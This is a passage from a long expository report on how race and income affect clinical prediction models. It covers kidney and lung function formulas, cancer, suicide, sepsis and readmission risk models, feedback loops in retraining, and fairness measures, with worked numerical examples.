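Transplants are the clearest case of a hospital system trying to repair past harm as well as change the formula. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data, the national transplant network banned formulas with a race term in July 2022 and began to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates in January 2023. To qualify, a candidate needed documents showing an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or less without it.

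By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) summarises a study of 181,314 candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues, who estimated that the policy raised transplants among Black candidates by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and found no significant change among other candidates. Rates then declined slowly, at the same pace in both groups. A kidney specialist told HCPLive that the policy had now made up for past harm, but that money and social circumstances still kept many people from being listed.

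The correction depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Only 109 received extra waiting time, and 104 did not have the laboratory results they needed. A patient who had seldom had blood tests could lose years of waiting time because of the old formula and have no way to prove it. Boston Medical Center, where some of Khazanchi's team work, also reports that transplant centres have applied the correction unevenly.

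Race affected the supply of kidneys too. The national network scored donor kidneys on an index, with higher scores indicating a greater risk of failure. If the donor was Black, the index raised the score by up to 20%, according to the network's own report (OPTN, 2025). The network removed race from the index in October 2024.

### What counts as a normal breath

Lung tests present a harder choice, because the same result can determine whether a person gets treatment, a job or compensation. In spirometry, a patient blows into a machine that measures FEV₁, the volume of air breathed out in the first second. The clinic compares it with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2005, professional societies recommended expected values that also depended on race. The most widely used set, GLI-2012, had separate values for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast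 Asian people. GLI-Global, which replaced it in 2022, gives the four groups equal weight and produces the same expected value for people of the same age, sex and height, regardless of race.

On average, Black Americans have lower lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. A race-specific formula treats this gap as normal. If pollution, dangerous work or poverty caused some of the gap, the formula treats that damage as normal too.

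Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured where the race-averaged formula falls between the two older ones:

share = (averaged value − Black value) / (white value − Black value).

For Black adults the share was 0.62, so using the formula amounts to assuming that harmful living conditions caused 62% of the gap. Its developers did not estimate that figure; they chose the weights to represent groups equally. Earlier work by the same researchers attributed 26% of the gap to social conditions, which may be too low because a survey cannot record everything that damages lungs over a lifetime.

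Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.60 litres and the expected value for a white man of his age and height is 4.00 litres. Researchers who studied asbestos workers proposed in 1974 that the expected value for a Black man should be divided by a correction factor of 1.132, which lowers it to 3.53 litres.

| Expected value | Litres | The man's result |
|---|---|---|
| Black value | 3.53 | 74% |
| 26% of the gap due to living conditions | 3.66 | 71% |
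| 62% of the gap due to living conditions | 3.82 | 68% |
| White value | 4.00 | 65% |

A Black man's lung test result can be below 70% of the predicted value under the race-averaged formula but not under the race-specific one. The race-averaged formula would then qualify him for a disability scheme that pays people below 70%, but it would also lead a fire service with the same cutoff to reject him. This conflict dates back to at least 1978, when the US workplace safety regulator required race adjustment in a rule for cotton workers so that employers would not turn away Black applicants because of lung tests.

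*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the national effects of moving to GLI-Global, a race-free equation. The change could alter the classification of lung impairment for 12.5 million Americans, eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million and military disability compensation for 413,000. Diagnoses of lung impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people, according to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

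*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that a new race-neutral formula for interpreting lung function tests raised the recorded severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients tested and lowered it for 19.3% of white patients.

The evidence for the new formula comes partly from patient outcomes. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which the same low lung volume meant a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were also no better at explaining breathlessness or lung damage on CT scans.

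Adibi and Sadatsafavi show the limits of such comparisons, because a formula can predict death well and still be a bad definition of healthy lungs. They tested a deliberately absurd formula that expects every adult to breathe out the same volume, whatever their age, sex or height. Among people with lung disease, symptoms or a history of smoking, it predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. This is probably because old people breathe out less air and die sooner, so a formula that ignores age turns the lung test into a rough measure of age.

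### When race corrects for poor data

The strongest evidence for including race comes from a case where the records are less reliable for one group. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but doctors may not ask about it, and patients may not know. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 Black and white adults in the south-eastern United States, most of whom joined the study through community health centres.

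Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed it within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by a factor of 1.74 among white participants but made no difference among Black participants (0.98). Reporting no family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black participant than for a white one.

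Two models used the same standard risk factors. The race-blind model gave family history a single odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The other model included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. Its odds ratios for family history were 1.80 for white participants and 1.80 × 0.564 = 1.02 for Black participants. Among people with no known family history, the odds in this model were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for white participants.

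The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk, and adding race improved calibration for both groups. The share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a screening programme that used the model that included race would invite more of them. Ranking improved only slightly, with the AUROC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Adding education, household income and insurance did not change the main findings.

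Including race raised Black people's scores in the cancer model and lowered them in the Boston admission model, probably because the models' labels differ. The cancer label came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, so it depended less on one hospital's choices, though it still misses undiagnosed cancers. The admission label records whom the hospital chose to admit. If a group's labels are too low, including race helps the model lower that group's scores to match. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that race adjustment may fail or cause harm when the label is biased.

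### Objections and replies

Critics of race terms argue that they turn a social category into a biological one, and the history of lung testing supports the concern. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that the first person to report lung volumes by race was Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor who claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. The modern categories are also crude. GLI-2012 took its values for Black people from American data only, and at some study sites the investigators assigned a single racial category to every participant. A race term applies the same correction to all Black patients, but *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* notes that those at one safety-net hospital included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as Americans whose families had lived in the country for generations.

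Including race in a model can also hide the cause of a difference between groups and help preserve it. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its estimates were lower for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from trying and made another caesarean more likely. If poorer care had contributed to their lower success rate, the calculator made the effects of that care a reason to offer them less choice.

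Defenders reply that removing race can make a formula less accurate for the patients its removal is meant to protect. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that under the 2009 kidney formula, a given eGFR corresponded to nearly the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black people, while under the 2021 formula it does not. An estimate that is too low can bring a patient onto a transplant list sooner, but it can also lead to an unnecessary diagnosis. Two professional societies have kept race in their calculators, one for thoracic surgery and the other for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for underserved patients.

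In the kidney case, critics have a good alternative, which is to measure something better. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites research in which race made no difference to the accuracy of formulas based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood. The cystatin C test is more expensive than the creatinine test and less widely available. For the cancer model, the equivalent would be to record family history properly. Zink and colleagues agree that better data should be the goal, but defend race adjustment as a way to use the data that exist now. This defense is reasonable for a screening invitation, where a higher score leads to a useful test and does little harm. It is much weaker for a calculator that steers women away from an option, or for one whose label reflects unequal treatment.

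Patients seem less troubled by race terms than professional societies are. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi and others, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, and 12.8% agreed that clinicians should never use it. But between 22% and 43%, depending on the tool, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred the race-specific formula and 28.2% the race-averaged one. In another survey, of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific formula and 64% the race-averaged one.

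### Practice in late 2026

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools. By May 2026, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, medical societies had removed race from their standard tools for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean.

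Removing race from a model does not always lead to more treatment for Black patients. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the older cardiovascular calculator estimated a higher risk for them than for other patients with the same risk factors, which gave them more reason to take statins.

Not every hospital updates its software when a medical society recommends a change. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems had adopted the 2021 kidney formula unevenly. In a New York coalition, five of the eight institutions that had chosen to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare*. Coordination can speed up adoption. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools, and AONL's *Health systems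 remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients there moved onto or up the transplant list after the switch to the new kidney formula.

Lesser-known race-based formulas get less attention. A brief from the California Health Care Foundation describes many of them in records software, laboratory reference ranges and departmental protocols. California's health systems have no consistent inventory of these formulas, so developers who use a score from one of them as a model input may not know that it already contains a race correction.

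### Income, deprivation and social need

If race often stands in for poverty, poor housing or lack of access to care, a model could use those factors directly. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* cites a study in which adding location, income, wealth, language and education improved predictions of hospital deaths among Black patients. The American Heart Association's newer cardiovascular equations leave out race and can include a deprivation score for the patient's area.

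The evidence does not show that variables such as income, education and insurance can generally replace race. In Zink and colleagues' study, race still mattered after the researchers added all three, because none of them identified the patients whose family history was unreliable. The researchers could adjust for income, which health records rarely contain, only because participants had reported it in a survey.

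Social variables can be misused in the same way as race. A model that predicts cost could use a deprivation score to rank people in poor areas lower, just as it could use distance from a clinic. If the model were trained to predict illness instead, the same variable could rank them higher and bring them more tests. Patients may also not welcome replacing race with social variables. In the 43-country survey, 47.1% were comfortable with a postcode as an input, far fewer than were comfortable with race.

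## From a skewed score to a gap in care

A model's score affects patients only when someone acts on it, so the harm from a skewed score depends heavily on how hospitals use it. Some hospitals alert staff to every patient whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Others rank patients by score and take the highest-ranked until their places are full. Staff can usually overrule the result, although doctors in the care management programme did little to correct it.

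### The same error under different rules

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same mix of risks for an undetected disease. In each group, 50 people have a 40% risk, 100 have a 20% risk, 250 have a 10% risk and 600 have a 2% risk, so 77 people in each group are ill. The model scores the first group correctly but estimates everyone's risk in the second group at half its true value.

| Lowest score that brings an invitation | Invited from the correctly scored group | Invited from the underscored group |
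|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 (20 ill) | 0 |
| 15% | 150 (40 ill) | 50 (20 ill) |
| 4% | 400 (65 ill) | 400 (65 ill) |

The error excludes everyone in the second group at the highest threshold but makes no difference at the lowest, because everyone with a true risk of 10% or more still qualifies there. Programmes with few places, which take only the patients with the highest scores, are therefore the most sensitive to this kind of error.

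Lists of 50, 200 and 800 places would select the same people as these thresholds, but with a fixed number of places the first group gains from the error. With correct scores, a threshold of 15% would invite 150 people from each group. The error reduces the second group's invitations by 100 and leaves the first group's unchanged. A list of 200 with correct scores would take about 100 people from each group, and the error moves 50 of those places from the second group to the first.

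### Double-booking patients who may not come

A high score can also lead to worse service. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some use a model to predict who will not come and book a second patient into the same slot. If two patients share a slot and each has a 40% chance of not coming, both turn up 36% of the time and one has to wait. With a 10% chance each, both would turn up 81% of the time. A clinic that wants short queues and busy doctors therefore double-books the patients with the highest predicted risk of not coming.

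*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. The best existing scheduling methods made Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer. This could happen even if the predictions were accurate, because patients who turned up still had to wait in the worst slots. If people miss appointments because they have no car or cannot leave work, such a system gives the worst service to those who already find it hardest to attend.

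The usual scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. Samorani and colleagues replaced the total waiting time in that sum with the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. This removed the racial gap in waiting time while keeping the weighted sum similar, which methods that ignored race could not do. The team tested the schedules on simulated and real appointment data and did not report a clinic adopting the new method.

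### Suicide-risk models

Several American health systems use prediction models to find patients at risk of suicide and offer them help. Yates Coley and colleagues built two models to predict suicide within 90 days, using nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven health systems. They trained the models on a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) gives the AUROC for each group.

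| Recorded race or ethnicity | Logistic regression | Random forest (a machine-learning method) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The gap was much larger at the top of the list, where clinicians would act. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), the 5% of visits that one model scored highest accounted for nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The AUROC of 0.775 for Black patients looks respectable because it reflects the whole ranking, not just the highest scores.

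The estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise because, even with both halves combined, only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide. The researchers could not say why the models did worse for these groups. Barriers to mental health care may have left less information in their records, clinicians may have diagnosed them less often, and officials may have misclassified some suicides as accidents.

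The study also did not show that patients were harmed, because health systems were not using these two models. Kaiser Permanente was using other models, which predicted suicide attempts, and an audit of the one in Washington state found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

Results for other models that predict attempts are mixed. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes a test on 1.4 million visits in Northern California. The AUROC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups. At a 5% false positive rate, however, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, who had the highest rate of attempts, to 48% for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. At a 1% false positive rate, it ranged from 7%, for patients whose race was "other" or unreported, to 38%.

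*Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, by contrast, found that flags were correct more often for Black patients than for white patients. Clinicians would have had to screen 176 flagged Black patients to find one who attempted suicide, compared with 373 flagged white patients. These figures don't show how many Black patients who attempted suicide the model missed.

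Small numbers of minority patients affect this research too. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models had a sensitivity of zero for Black patients, but one test set included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide and another included twelve. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that the original validation of one earlier model reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

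### A sepsis alert in use

Epic, a large supplier of records software, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 American hospitals were using its second version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had introduced this version.

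The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Wong and colleagues audited the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance followed each group's baseline rate of sepsis, with no major deviations. They did not break the results down by insurance, but the AUROC was highest (0.92) at MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients who cannot pay.

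The audit counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Based on the study's counts, recorded sepsis was between 1.6 and 2.2 times as common in white patients' encounters as in Black patients' at all four sites. Differences in age and illness may account for much of this. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues found a gap in blood cultures among matched emergency patients in Michigan, but it is far too small to explain the difference. If doctors miss more infections in Black patients, however, an audit that uses these labels would not count the missed ones.

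The older version of the model performed worse at every site, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, this version had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. If hospitals with less money are slower to upgrade, their patients will get the weaker alert.

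The benefit of an alert also depends on how staff respond. BlackDoctor.pro's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* describes another system, TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients were not randomly assigned to quick or slow confirmation, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. Still, alerts that are equally accurate for two groups can lead to unequal care if staff respond faster to one of them.

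### How fewer flags lead to lower scores

Once a hospital acts on a model's scores, the scores affect the next set of training data. Patients with low scores are flagged less often, so they get fewer tests and fewer of their cases are recorded. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients are at low risk.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) provides direct evidence for the link between flags and tests. It analysed the records of BEACON, a deployed alarm system whose predictions include respiratory failure. Staff tested 74% of patients in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods. The model also relied partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests, as a sign of their concern. A score could therefore fall because the data were out of date, and a clinician might mistake this for recovery.

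Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 new people a year from each of two groups and can run 1,000 tests a year. In each group, 10% of people have an undetected disease. In the first year the clinic gives 600 tests to the first group and 400 to the second, choosing people at random within each group. It finds 60 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. If untested people count as healthy, the retrained model predicts a 6% risk for the first group and 4% for the second. The table shows the average number of cases found in each group if the clinic retrains the model every year.

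| How the clinic allocates tests after the first year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 60 and 40 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| In proportion to the scores | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Half at random, half in proportion to the scores | 60 and 40 | 55 and 45 | 52.5 and 47.5 |

Under the first rule, the second group disappears from the records after one retraining and never returns, because patients with a predicted risk of zero get no tests that could correct the prediction. Under the second rule, the original gap stays the same indefinitely. Under the third, it halves every year. Retraining therefore corrects the model only if some tests are given regardless of its scores.

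### What theory and simulations add

The loop can also run through doctors' own use of the records. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, modelled what happens when a recorded history of disease leads to more testing, as a father's prostate cancer does for his son. If a family history has no effect on the true risk, the apparent effect is

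observed risk ratio = detection rate with a known history / detection rate without one.

Suppose a family history of a cancer has no effect on a man's risk, but doctors find 80% of cancers in men with a known family history and 40% in other men. Family history will then appear to double the risk. If 10% of men in every generation get the cancer, in the long run only 4.2% of men will have a known family history, although 10% have an affected father.

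In this model, the false doubling of risk persists. But if two groups have the same detection rates but start with different amounts of recorded history, the difference between them fades within a few generations, because men with no known history still get some tests. The gap lasts only if doctors keep testing the groups differently.

In other loops, the decision changes the outcome itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a loop self-fulfilling when a model leads to decisions that confirm its predictions, and gives the example of a model that predicts death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore offer only comfort care, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the record.

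Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used data from 31,269 intensive-care patients in Boston to simulate how a model's errors can feed back into its training data. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's label to "died" before the next retraining. When clinicians always trusted the model, its false positive rate rose from 20% with each update, while the AUROC hardly changed. Sceptical clinicians slowed the rise considerably. The study did not compare racial or income groups.

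Such errors can level off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system in which each decision raised or lowered the chance of the outcome by 20%. The model started without bias, but its errors grew in opposite directions for two groups before settling at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Learning about patients the model passes over

In the clinic example, random tests closed the gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, studied the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A bank might want equally creditworthy people in two groups to have the same chance of a loan. If it checks only people who got loans, the approval rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero. Likewise, if a hospital knows of a disease only in patients it tested, it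 will find that it tested every known case in every group.

Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's guesses helps only if the guesses are good. For the difference between two groups' rates of an outcome, Valdrighi and colleagues proved that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group whose outcome nobody observed and ε is the average error of the guesses for those people. Suppose two groups have the same rate of a disease, 40% of one group and 80% of the other are untested, and the guesses are 5 points too low for both. The better-tested group then appears to have a rate 2 points higher.

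The proposed solution is a decision rule that accepts more uncertain applicants, so that the lender learns about people it would otherwise reject. In a simulation of lending, the true gap between groups was 0.30 to 0.41 under methods that used data only from accepted applicants and 0.03 under the new rule. The new rule earned the lender about 23% less than a rule designed only to maximise earnings. In a simulation of school admissions, no method brought the gap below 0.12. None of the experiments used health data.

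A hospital cannot send patients home at random, although a clinic could offer extra blood tests that way with little risk. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way around this for models that predict whether a patient will return after discharge. The hospital never learns what would have happened if it had kept a patient longer. If it discharges patients as soon as their predicted risk falls below a threshold, their stays cluster around a few lengths, and retraining may never correct the model's mistakes about longer stays.

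Under the alternative, the hospital sets a target for how many patients remain. Each day it discharges the patients who would gain least from staying, until it reaches the target. Similar patients leave earlier on busy days and later on quiet ones, so the hospital observes outcomes after every length of stay. The researchers proved that, with random daily arrivals, the retrained model approaches the true risks however biased it was at first, provided its formula can represent them. If the same number of patients arrived every day, the bias could persist.

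In a simulation using data from an Indiana hospital, a model that initially underestimated Black patients' risk went through 50 rounds of retraining. Its typical error ended at 0.095, compared with 0.121 with a fixed threshold. Predictions improved for both Black and white patients, but the gap in error between them did not shrink.

The gap in readmission costs, excluding the risk that would remain even after the longest stay, was 38% to 63% smaller than under the two threshold rules tested. That gap had disadvantaged White patients. Black patients' total readmission costs stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to a higher baseline risk that a discharge rule cannot change.

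### Effects measured in patients

Most of this evidence concerns errors, simulated schedules or simulated retraining. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, warns that lower sensitivity for one group does not alone show harm. Few studies can show whether harm occurred. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reports that most of the studies it reviewed measured accuracy on past data, not effects on clinicians' work or patients' outcomes. Comparisons of care by race or income before and after a hospital introduced a prediction model appear to be even rarer.

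Black candidates received more kidney transplants after they were credited with the waiting time they had lost. This is the best evidence that changing a formula can narrow a gap in care, though a new formula alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

In sepsis, the clearest improvements across racial groups come from standardised treatment, without a prediction model. At eight Oregon hospitals in 2022, 63.2% of white patients and 45.7% of Black patients received antibiotics in time, according to *Closing the Gap*. After the hospitals introduced a standard set of orders for suspected sepsis, the rates improved in every racial group. The Society for Academic Emergency Medicine's *June 2025 Pick of the Month* describes a study in which Black patients had higher mortality than others before a hospital introduced a simple sepsis checklist, but not afterwards. Both studies compared earlier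 patients with later ones, so other changes in care may have contributed.

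## Measures that compare a model's errors across groups

A *fairness measure* is a statistic that compares a model's scores, errors or consequences between groups. A hospital has to choose a measure before it can say that a model treats two groups unequally, because the same model can look fair on one measure and very unfair on another.

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 people in an affluent district and 1,000 in a deprived one, where the disease is twice as common. Each person gets a risk score of either 60% or 10%, and the hospital flags everyone who scores 60%.

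| | Affluent district | Deprived district |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 400 |
| People flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Ill people among those flagged | 120 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Ill people among those not flagged | 80 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### Calibration within each group

A score is calibrated by group if, for every value s,

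P(ill | score = s, affluent) = P(ill | score = s, deprived) = s.

The score in the table passes. This measure tells a doctor whether a 60% risk means the same thing for every patient, which matters most when the number itself guides a treatment decision. With real scores, auditors usually sort each group's patients into bins by predicted risk and calculate

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group in the bin) × |actual rate − average predicted risk|.

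The result depends on how the auditor draws the bins, and the average can be low even when one bin has a large error. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit method tested on synthetic data, therefore also reports the largest error in any single bin.

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built models for 4,230 surgical patients. According to Healio (2023), the model without race had an ideal calibration slope of 1.00 overall but a slope of 1.51 among Black patients. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race and ethnicity improved the slope.

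A poor model can also easily be calibrated. If the hospital gave everyone in the deprived district their average risk of 40%, the score would be calibrated there but useless for deciding whom to test. And a score can be calibrated for the wrong outcome, as the care management algorithm was for cost.

### Equal error rates

*Equalised odds* requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. Roy and colleagues measure the departure from it as

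gap = the larger of |sensitivity A − sensitivity B| and |false positive rate A − false positive rate B|.

In the example, both differences are 30 points. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, compares only sensitivity. These measures start from the patient's true condition, so they show how likely an ill person is to get help and a well person is to get a needless alert.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. For readmission models, Roy and colleagues would prioritize missed cases, because a false alarm wastes a nurse's time while a missed patient goes home without support. For sepsis, they would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, since staff start to ignore alarms when there are too many. When a model predicts death in intensive care, a false alarm can be serious too, because it may prompt a premature conversation about ending treatment.

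Error rates depend on the mix of patients as well as on the model, which weakens them as a measure of fairness. The hospital in the example treats any two people with the same risk identically, but its sensitivity is lower in the affluent district because more of the ill people there look low-risk on the available inputs.

### Equal selection rates

*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Auditors often accept a lower rate that is at least 0.8 times the higher one. This four-fifths rule comes from American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally a sign of adverse impact.

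In the example, the hospital flags 20% of one district and 60% of the other, a ratio of 0.33. A perfectly accurate test would also fail, because it would flag 20% and 40%, a ratio of 0.5. Conversely, a model with unequal errors can pass. Suppose two other groups of the same size each have 100 ill people and 150 flagged people, but the model flags 80 of the ill people in one group and 40 in the other. The ratio is 1, although sensitivity is 80% in one group and 40% in the other.

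An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who is ill, so undiagnosed disease cannot distort them. They are most informative when there is good reason to think that two groups have similar needs.

The rule has no special standing in medicine, and its legal basis is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June that the employment guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the agency that enforces employment law scheduled its final action on withdrawing part of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027.

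### Ranking within and across groups

The AUROC within each district is 0.75, so the score separates ill people from well people equally well in both. Yet patients from different groups often compete for the same places. The cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, compares an ill person from one group with a well person from the other:

xAUC(A, B) = P(score of an ill person in A > score of a well person in B),

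with ties counting as half. An ill person from the affluent district outranks a well person from the deprived one only 60% of the time. An ill person from the deprived district outranks a well person from the affluent one 90% of the time.

Unlike AUROC within groups, xAUC can show that a model ranks a whole group too low. But real differences in illness between groups also affect xAUC, which is why the example has a gap between 60% and 90% even though every score is right.

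### Why one score cannot satisfy every measure

The example is calibrated but fails equalised odds, and no amount of care in building the score would have avoided this kind of conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves it in general. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, x the average score of its well members and y the average score of its ill members. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to the number of ill people, so

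(1 − p)x + p·y = p.

If a score is calibrated, the average score in each district equals the district's rate of illness, p. This gives the equation py + (1 − p)x = p, where x is the average score of well people and y is the average score of ill people. In the affluent district p is 20%, x is 15% and y is 40%. In the deprived district p is 40%, x is 30% and y is 55%. If x and y had to be the same in both districts, the only values that would solve both equations are x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that every well person gets a score of 0 and every ill person a score of 100%. A calibrated score can therefore have the same x and the same y in both groups only if the groups have the same rate of illness or the model predicts perfectly.

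The same thing happens with a threshold. If v is the share of flagged people who are ill, then

false positive rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v.

If two groups have the same v and the same sensitivity but different rates of illness, their false positive rates have to differ.

The result shows only that differences in the rate of illness make some gaps unavoidable, and a model's gaps can be far larger than those differences require. Applying it also assumes that the recorded rates are accurate. If the deprived district's recorded rate were low only because doctors had tested fewer people there, the conflict would be partly an artefact of the records.

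### Readmission models in Maryland and Florida

Hospitals use readmission models to decide who gets help after discharge, such as home visits. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, reviewed four common ones and found no study that had compared any of them across racial or income groups. They assessed the models qualitatively, using 11 questions about each model's design, data and use. All four models predict a return to hospital, which concerned the researchers because returning depends on access to care as well as on need.

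*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the common models on 10.6 million discharges. The table gives results for the most accurate one, a model from the agency that runs Medicare, after the researchers refitted it to each state's data. They tested it only on medical admissions, but the readmission rates cover all discharges. "Low income" means that the patient lived in the poorest quarter of the state's postcode areas.

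| | White | Black | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland: readmission rate | 11.1% | 12.8% | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| Maryland: readmitted patients missed | 31% | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| Maryland: false positive rate | 31% | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| Florida: readmission rate | 13.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Florida: readmitted patients missed | 41% | 28% | 40% | 35% |
| Florida: false positive rate | 30% | 38% | 31% | 34% |

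The model appears to have served white and better-off patients worse, because it missed their readmissions more often. The other two models showed the same pattern and missed far more cases overall (59% to 75%). The difference between groups follows partly from arithmetic, because a group with higher average risk has a larger share of its patients above any threshold, whether or not they are later readmitted.

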